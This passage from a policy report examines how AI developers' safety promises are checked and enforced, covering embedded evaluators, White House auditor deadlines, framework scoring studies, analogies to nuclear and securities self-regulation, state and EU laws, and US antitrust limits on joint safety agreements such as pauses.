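Accenture's position is more awkward because Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its evaluation work. Each company also expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Stanciuc (2026) points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), it also acknowledges that no standards exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report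 it.

Karpf doubts that better funding would be enough. He notes that Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. An evaluator who works in the same office and has the same skills, but earns a fifth as much, will eventually apply for a job there. If the evaluator earns as much as the staff, the money will probably come from people with a stake in the company. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed. A levy on all developers could separate an evaluator's pay from any one client, and a waiting period before evaluators can join a developer could slow the movement of staff, but neither would stop a company from ending access it had granted voluntarily.

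*Independent AI auditors have a recruitment problem* (Irwin, 2026) reports that too few people have the technical and legal skills for continuous oversight, and that training more may take longer than lawmakers expect. If every developer needs auditors at once, some may hire firms that know little about frontier models.

### The December 31 deadline

The White House Accord called for outside auditors but set no dates. On December 3, 2026, its six corporate signatories agreed on some with the administration's Super Intelligence (SI) Force, a task force chaired by the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, reported the auditor deadline the next day. The White House had published the commitments that evening in a post on X, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*,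 which lists them:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls in place. It will also aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

These pledges are voluntary, and the companies set no date for the auditors to finish their work. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls a month before the deadline for having standards for them to apply. IT之家's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026) adds that nobody has fully defined the "key areas" that the controls must cover. The hiring deadline therefore helps with access, but a company could meet it and still leave its auditor with little to test.

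### What scores of public documents can show

Two studies from 2025 scored companies' promises and how far the companies could show they had kept them. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December against 65 weighted criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it assigns responsibility for them. Each of the 780 scores comes with supporting quotations and a suggested improvement.

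Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, Cohere scored lowest, at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so a shared standard built only from existing practices could require much more than most companies promise. The gap between the combined best practices and the median was widest in governance, at 75% versus 20%. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit.

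The scores are most useful for showing how clear the companies' commitments are. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many reserved the right to "consider" a pause or to act "as appropriate", and an auditor cannot find a company in breach of a promise to consider something. Stelling and colleagues also warn that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together.

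In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) used a detailed scoring guide to assess public evidence that sixteen companies had kept eight commitments made to the Biden administration from 2023 onwards. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, while the average was just over half. On protecting model weights from theft, the average was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero.

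A zero in that study means that Wang and colleagues found no public evidence that the company protects its weights. The company may still have good security that it says little about, and a company that publishes a good policy may have staff who ignore it. Stelling and colleagues scored whether commitments were present, not whether companies carried them out. Both teams had to use judgement in applying their criteria, and their scores go out of date as companies revise their policies. METR's 2026 reviews of Anthropic draw on private evidence, so they can test claims that can't be tested by scoring documents, but they cover one company and are hard to compare with anything else.

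### Chemicals, nuclear power and stockbroking

Other industries have tried policing themselves, with varying amounts of help from the state. The American chemical industry's trade association launched the Responsible Care programme in the late 1980s, after a gas leak in Bhopal, India, had killed thousands of people. Members had to adopt its codes on safety and pollution, but the programme had no outside inspection and no real penalties. In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members' toxic emissions with those of similar chemical firms outside the programme. They found no evidence that the programme sped up improvement. Members improved more slowly than non-members, which suggests that some used the programme's good name as cover. The association later added independent certification.

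American nuclear operators went further after Three Mile Island by setting up an inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which sends teams of experts to plants and rates each one. INPO keeps the ratings from the public but presents them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives, which embarrasses poor performers in front of their peers. The industry's mutual insurer also considers the ratings when setting premiums.

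Joseph Rees describes the limits of peer pressure in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years, but the plant had not changed enough. In 1987 the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then pressed the owner's board, and senior executives left. INPO had the expertise to spot the problem early, but its criticism had more effect once the regulator had shown that it could shut a plant.

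Demis Hassabis's proposed testing body is modeled on FINRA, which federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join. FINRA can fine members, suspend them or bar them from the business, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules and hears appeals. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) also offers FINRA as a model for AI, along with the industry-led body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid under federal supervision. Unlike a broker, who cannot escape FINRA's rules by resigning, a developer could resign from the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI and go on selling its models, unless the law or its customers required membership.

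INPO's experience applies partly to AI, because an accident at one AI company would hurt the others too. But most nuclear utilities in INPO's early years were regional monopolies, so they could let a colleague from another utility inspect their plants without losing customers. OpenAI would not want Anthropic's engineers reading its training records, so independent evaluators matter more in AI. Antitrust law might also prevent the companies from punishing a careless rival themselves, for example by jointly refusing to do business with it.

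FINRA's examiners can also compare a broker's trades with detailed rules built up over decades, an advantage that legislation alone would not give an AI body. The science of testing AI models is much less settled, as Huo (2026) reports in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. A body with FINRA's powers but unreliable tests could punish the wrong companies or pass dangerous models.

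### How laws give company promises weight

California's SB 53 holds companies to their own published frameworks. It applies mainly to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models using very large amounts of computing power. These developers must also report critical safety incidents to the state. Stelling and colleagues note that a breach can bring a fine of up to $1 million, though it remains unclear what counts as a breach.

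If a company expects to earn an extra $100 million by releasing a model a month early, a $1 million fine will not stop it, even if the fine is certain. SB 53 may still deter companies through bad publicity or repeated fines. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since they would then have fewer commitments to violate. The law partly counters this by requiring them to publish and justify important changes to their frameworks.

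Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, defends the general approach of having companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasons, while public bodies check their claims. Ziosi sees this as a way to gather evidence while the technology is changing quickly. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. Illinois added outside audits in July 2026, although the auditors check only whether companies keep their own promises. A Massachusetts bill would require yearly compliance audits and independent assessments of catastrophic risk roughly every four months. In California, a new bill, the Assure Act, would place third-party auditors inside major AI companies, according to Washenko (2026), in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies*.

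The European Union gives companies less freedom over what their frameworks contain. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria for risk management. Signing is voluntary, and Meta refused in 2025, but the Act's duties apply either way. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

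Three federal proposals would go further than SB 53. Hashim and colleagues report that all three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, create a system for evaluating advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

| Law or proposal | Who sets the requirements | Who checks | Cost of failing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (in force) | Mostly the company | The state, without routine audits | Up to $1 million per violation |
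| EU AI Act and code (in force) | The EU, with detail in the code | The EU AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | No binding federal safety standards | Independent verification organisations | The government can block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act (bill) | The federal government, through licences | Independent verification organisations | No release without approval |
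| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | The federal government | Government evaluators inside companies | The government can block release, and developers are liable for some harms |

The SAFE AI Act would fix the most problems with checking and enforcement. It would give evaluators a legal right of access before a company used a model internally, the stage at which Apollo thinks current testing fails. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow, which makes it partly a pacing law. Its main weakness is that most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary would get emergency powers to halt a model almost at once.

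### Can voluntary checks work without penalties?

Speed is the best argument for voluntary standards. The six companies agreed to hire auditors about three months after signing the Accord, while all three federal proposals still have to pass Congress. Companies also have much of the expertise, and they can change a test as soon as it stops being useful. Irwin found that most people working on independent AI audits in the United States thought the government was too slow and bureaucratic to do the audits itself. Voluntary schemes can also show lawmakers what is practical. Anthropic has already let outsiders work alongside its staff, so it is harder for other companies to call such access impossible.

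Karpf replies that bank supervisors, whom Amodei cites as a precedent, are in the banks only because the government requires it and threatens heavy fines. Without that threat, he argues, this sort of monitoring does not work. Amodei partly agrees, since his proposed principles for legislation include audits and embedded evaluators. They differ over how far to trust the industry to design the rules. Karpf's suspicion gained some support in October with the leak of a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

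METR published a doubt about Anthropic's threshold without the threat of a government penalty, so Karpf's claim is too strong if it means that voluntary monitoring finds nothing. His objection is more convincing about what happens after a problem is found. Anthropic paid no fine and did not have to delay a model because of METR's finding, and a less willing company could refuse METR access. A developer could make a firmer commitment to evaluators' access, or to a common threshold, by writing it into its published framework. It could still remove the commitment later, but SB 53 would require it to explain the change publicly.

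## What antitrust law lets competitors agree

The agreements between competitors that would do most to slow a race are also the most likely to be illegal under antitrust law. A company can warn its rivals about a security flaw with little legal risk, but companies that jointly delay their models could owe their customers large damages.

### How courts judge agreements among rivals

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 bans contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It covers only agreements, so a company that delays a model on its own does not violate it, even if the company hopes its rivals will follow. But an agreement need not be written, and a court can infer one from what companies say and do.

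Some agreements, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output, are illegal per se. A plaintiff who proves such an agreement does not have to show that it harmed competition, and the companies cannot defend it by pointing to its benefits. Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must first show harm to competition, such as higher prices or worse products. The companies can then show that the agreement also helps competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a less restrictive agreement would have helped just as much.

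Safety alone does not count as a benefit to competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers forbade its members to discuss fees with a client until the client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would push engineers into cheap, dangerous work, an argument much like the one about a race to the bottom in AI. The Supreme Court rejected the defence in 1978 as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, takes the case to mean that courts are unlikely to accept that competition is too dangerous for a particular industry.

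The ruling still allows companies to argue that a standard improves competition. For example, a common test with published results would help buyers compare the safety of AI models, and its sponsors could defend it in court on that ground without claiming that competition itself is the problem. It is hard to see how the same argument could justify a joint delay.

Both the government and private plaintiffs can sue, and private plaintiffs who win receive three times their losses. If ten million subscribers each lost $1 a month for a year, their losses would total $120 million and the award would be $360 million. Even a company that expects to win may prefer to avoid years of litigation.

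### Safety rules that served the companies

The steel industry once used a safety code to keep out a rival product. A private body, the National Fire Protection Association, writes the National Electrical Code, which many American states and cities adopt as law. In 1980 its members voted on whether to permit plastic conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires. Makers of steel conduit had recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change, which failed by 394 to 390. A maker of plastic conduit sued, and a jury awarded it $3.8 million in damages, which were then tripled.

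The steel companies replied that they had in effect been lobbying governments, which antitrust law permits. The Supreme Court rejected that defense in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) because companies with a financial stake had packed a private vote. The steel companies had also argued that burning plastic gives off toxic fumes, but the Court did not need to decide whether this was true to deny them immunity.

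An AI standards body would invite the same complaint if its leading members wrote tests that only their own kind of product could pass. Open membership, balanced voting, published evidence and a right of appeal would help it defend itself. A 2004 federal law requires courts to judge standards bodies that follow such procedures under the rule of reason, and limits their liability to actual damages if they notify the government. The law does not protect the companies that take part.

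The car industry shows that cooperation can also delay safety improvements. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four main American carmakers and their trade association, alleging that they had conspired since 1953 to delay pollution controls. The companies had agreed to share patents on the equipment, which looked helpful. According to the government, they had also agreed that none would install new devices before the others. If one company had shown that a device worked, regulators could have demanded it from all of them. The companies settled that year without admitting wrongdoing, under a consent decree that barred such agreements.

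In a similar case involving a technical specification, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million in 2021 for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. These cases are a reason to write a safety standard as a minimum that every company is free to exceed.

Antitrust enforcement can also discourage companies from accepting stricter rules. In July 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to meet tighter emission limits than the Trump administration was planning. The Justice Department opened an inquiry into whether they had colluded, then closed it in February 2020 without taking action. John Elias, a department lawyer, later told Congress that the inquiry had begun the day after the president attacked the deal on Twitter. An AI company could face a similar inquiry if it agrees to a standard that a government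 dislikes.

### Four agreements, from low to high risk

**Sharing threat information.** A company that tells its rivals about a jailbreak does not limit anyone's output or prices, so the rule of reason would apply and the antitrust risk is low, though it rises if the warning also reveals release dates or plans for unreleased models. Companies are still cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's director, Chris Meserole, testified that its members had not even discussed how to counter distillation (training a model on a stronger model's outputs). Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* (2026) quotes him as blaming "existing antitrust concerns".

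**Adopting a common test.** In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) argues that joint testing and standard-setting would make results comparable and expose individual companies' blind spots. If each company still decides when to release its models, a court would probably apply the rule of reason. The main danger is a test designed to exclude a rival, as in *Allied Tube*. Here too, companies may be more cautious than the law requires. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, but only publicly released ones. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may explain why they left out unreleased models.

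If three developers agreed to hold back any model that fails a biological-weapons test, customers would get some models later or not at all, so a plaintiff could call the agreement a limit on output. The companies would call it a minimum quality standard and ask the court to apply the rule of reason, but neither side could be confident of winning.

Antitrust risk depends on how the agreement is designed. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that a developer pause work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and that other developers then pause work on similar models. Felstead sees little legal risk if each company decides for itself whether to pause, and much more if they sign a formal agreement. Separate contracts with a common auditor would be easier to defend than a formal agreement, though one company's failed test could still halt another company's product. An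 agreement that holds back only the model that failed would avoid this problem. Large customers could also each decide to buy only models that pass, which requires no agreement among developers.

**Jointly slowing development.** An agreement to slow development comes closest to the output limits that courts condemn per se. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause credible, such as firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed. He allows that a court might be more lenient because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no dealings with the companies. But a company's lawyers would have little reason to count on that leniency.

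### Europe allows more room for benefits

EU competition law also bans agreements that restrict competition, but Article 101(3) of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union exempts those that meet four conditions. The agreement must improve products or promote technical or economic progress, give consumers a fair share of the benefit, restrict competition no more than necessary, and leave substantial competition in place. In 1999 the European Commission used this exemption to allow washing-machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. Buyers had fewer machines to choose from, but they saved electricity and the environment benefited.

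That decision is a helpful precedent for companies that want to withhold models that fail a safety test, but less so for a general slowdown, which would delay good products along with dangerous ones. In *AI & Antitrust* (2021), Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield examined proposals for cooperation among AI developers under EU law, including OpenAI's promise to stop competing with and start helping a safety-conscious project that came close to building human-level AI. They found real tension with competition law, but argued that careful design could reduce it. A developer that sells worldwide would have to satisfy both EU and US law, so Europe's greater flexibility would not protect it from an American lawsuit.

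### Buist v. Anthropic

The first major test of these questions is a lawsuit that four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini filed in a federal court in California on September 18, 2026. They are suing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers across the country. They allege that the companies agreed to improve their products more slowly and so made the subscriptions less valuable. According to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026), the plaintiffs date most of the alleged coordination to September 12, when Amodei published his essay on pacing. OpenAI's Sam Altman, Musk and Hassabis all publicly supported his proposals that day.

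*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the plaintiffs rely on press reports and executives' public statements, and have no internal documents or confidential witnesses. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption, and a colleague confirmed that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present Amodei's request as evidence that the companies knew of the legal risk, and Altman's reply as evidence of intent. If courts accept this argument, companies will have a reason not to ask for permission in public.

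The plaintiffs still have to prove that the companies made an agreement and did not just publicly support the same idea. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Supreme Court held that similar conduct by rivals is not enough without facts that suggest they agreed on it. The companies' private talks are better evidence, but they may have been about testing standards rather than pace. To win damages, the subscribers would also have to show that the products were worse than they would otherwise have been. They do not allege that the companies' safety fears are fake, and under *Professional Engineers* they do not need to. No ruling had been reported by early December.

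### What the Banks–Schiff bill would protect

A bill before the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would exempt some of this cooperation from antitrust law. Its sponsors are Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat. The bill covers risks such as theft or distillation of models by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, help with weapons of mass destruction, attacks on critical infrastructure, and loss of human control over AI.

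The bill would let companies exchange information and assistance to deal with these risks. They could also agree to delay or limit the development or release of AI, provided they first notified the Justice Department in writing.

| Agreement | Likely treatment under current US law | Treatment under the bill |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Rule of reason, low risk | Protected |
| Adopting a common test | Rule of reason, low risk if the process is fair | Protects exchanges of test methods, less clearly a duty to use them |
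| Refusing to release models that fail | Uncertain | Protected after notice |
| Jointly slowing development | May be illegal per se | Protected after notice |

To claim the protection in a lawsuit, the companies would have to prove that they had acted in good faith and that no more than an insubstantial part of their conduct had another purpose. That could be difficult for a market leader, since a pause might also preserve its lead. The attorney general could still seek to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the overall risk.

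The bill's test of purpose is demanding, but its safeguards on agreements to delay a model are weaker than that test suggests. Companies would have to notify the Justice Department but would not need its approval. The department would have to keep the notices secret, so customers and smaller rivals might not learn why a model was late. The bill expressly does not protect price-fixing and boycotts disguised as information sharing, but that clause does not mention agreements to delay.

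Members introduced the bill in both chambers on July 23, and there was no report of a vote by early December. Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* that senators had at one point separately secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence policy bill.

### Exemption, guidance or public rules

Supporters of an exemption cite the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In 2014, the antitrust agencies had said that antitrust law should not block companies from sharing information about cyber threats, but companies remained unsure until Congress put that protection into statute. Just Security's article argues that AI companies need the same certainty, though its writers are not neutral because they had advised the bill's sponsors. Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI, quoted by the Office of Senator Banks (2026), said that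 companies able to coordinate without legal risk would "lose the excuse for staying silent".

The US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) reports that most antitrust experts who answered the business lobby's question opposed a formal exemption. The experts most often welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies instead. One noted that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another feared that technology would soon make rules written by Congress obsolete, whereas agencies can amend or withdraw guidance more easily. At least one respondent thought explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance.

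In late 2024 the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration among competitors without replacing them, and in 2026 they asked for comments on new ones. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked the agencies to address AI safety specifically. Guidance would show companies when the federal government was likely to sue, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue, so it would not have prevented *Buist*.

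A company can also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. ProMarket recommends these letters to keep a security coalition from becoming a cartel. They often take months, which is too slow for an urgent security flaw. A standards body such as SAFA has more time and could submit its membership rules and testing procedures before it starts work.

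The White House's encouragement does not give the companies antitrust immunity. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), the Supreme Court held that informal approval from officials did not give oil companies immunity for fixing prices. The six companies that signed the White House Accord therefore need to be careful about what they agree at their regular meetings. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the companies asked Congress and regulators for an exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, but the administration has resisted.

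Government-run standards would avoid most of the antitrust problem. A company that obeys a law is not conspiring with its competitors, and companies may lobby for such a law together. One of the Chamber's experts preferred regulation for this kind of risk, and Felstead calls a statutory duty to stop at dangerous thresholds the cleanest solution. The federal licensing and evaluation bills now in Congress would be a step toward such standards, but until one passes, companies have to work within existing antitrust law.

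### Would a standard shut out smaller developers?

"Moat-digging" is the charge that leading companies want rules because rules keep competitors out. It has some force because compliance can take a larger share of a small company's revenue. If a full set of tests costs $5 million, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.05% of it, while one with $50 million spends 10%. Smaller companies may also be unable to afford the legal advice they need to join a standards body safely. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) argues in its *Response to the FTC DOJ Request for Comment* (2026) that unclear antitrust rules can lead small firms to abandon even lawful cooperation.

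Clearer law would reduce legal costs, and the Banks–Schiff bill would protect small companies as well as large ones. A capability threshold would exempt developers of weaker models, and publicly funded tests could help the rest. These measures won't help if the leading companies can raise the requirements whenever a rival starts to catch up, so smaller developers and independent experts need to be able to vote on the standard as well as comment on it.

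Open-weight developers cannot meet a rule that requires them to monitor every user or withdraw a model after release. Like the makers of plastic conduit, they could argue that their rivals had written the rule to suit their own products. But open-weight models do carry a different risk, because a user can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model. A fairer standard would specify the danger to be avoided and let developers choose how to avoid it. An open-weight developer could then pass by showing that its model cannot give substantial help with a biological weapon even after someone has removed its safeguards. If the model failed, the developer would have to keep the weights private or make the model less dangerous. That burden would result from the model's risk, whatever the developer's competitors hoped to gain.
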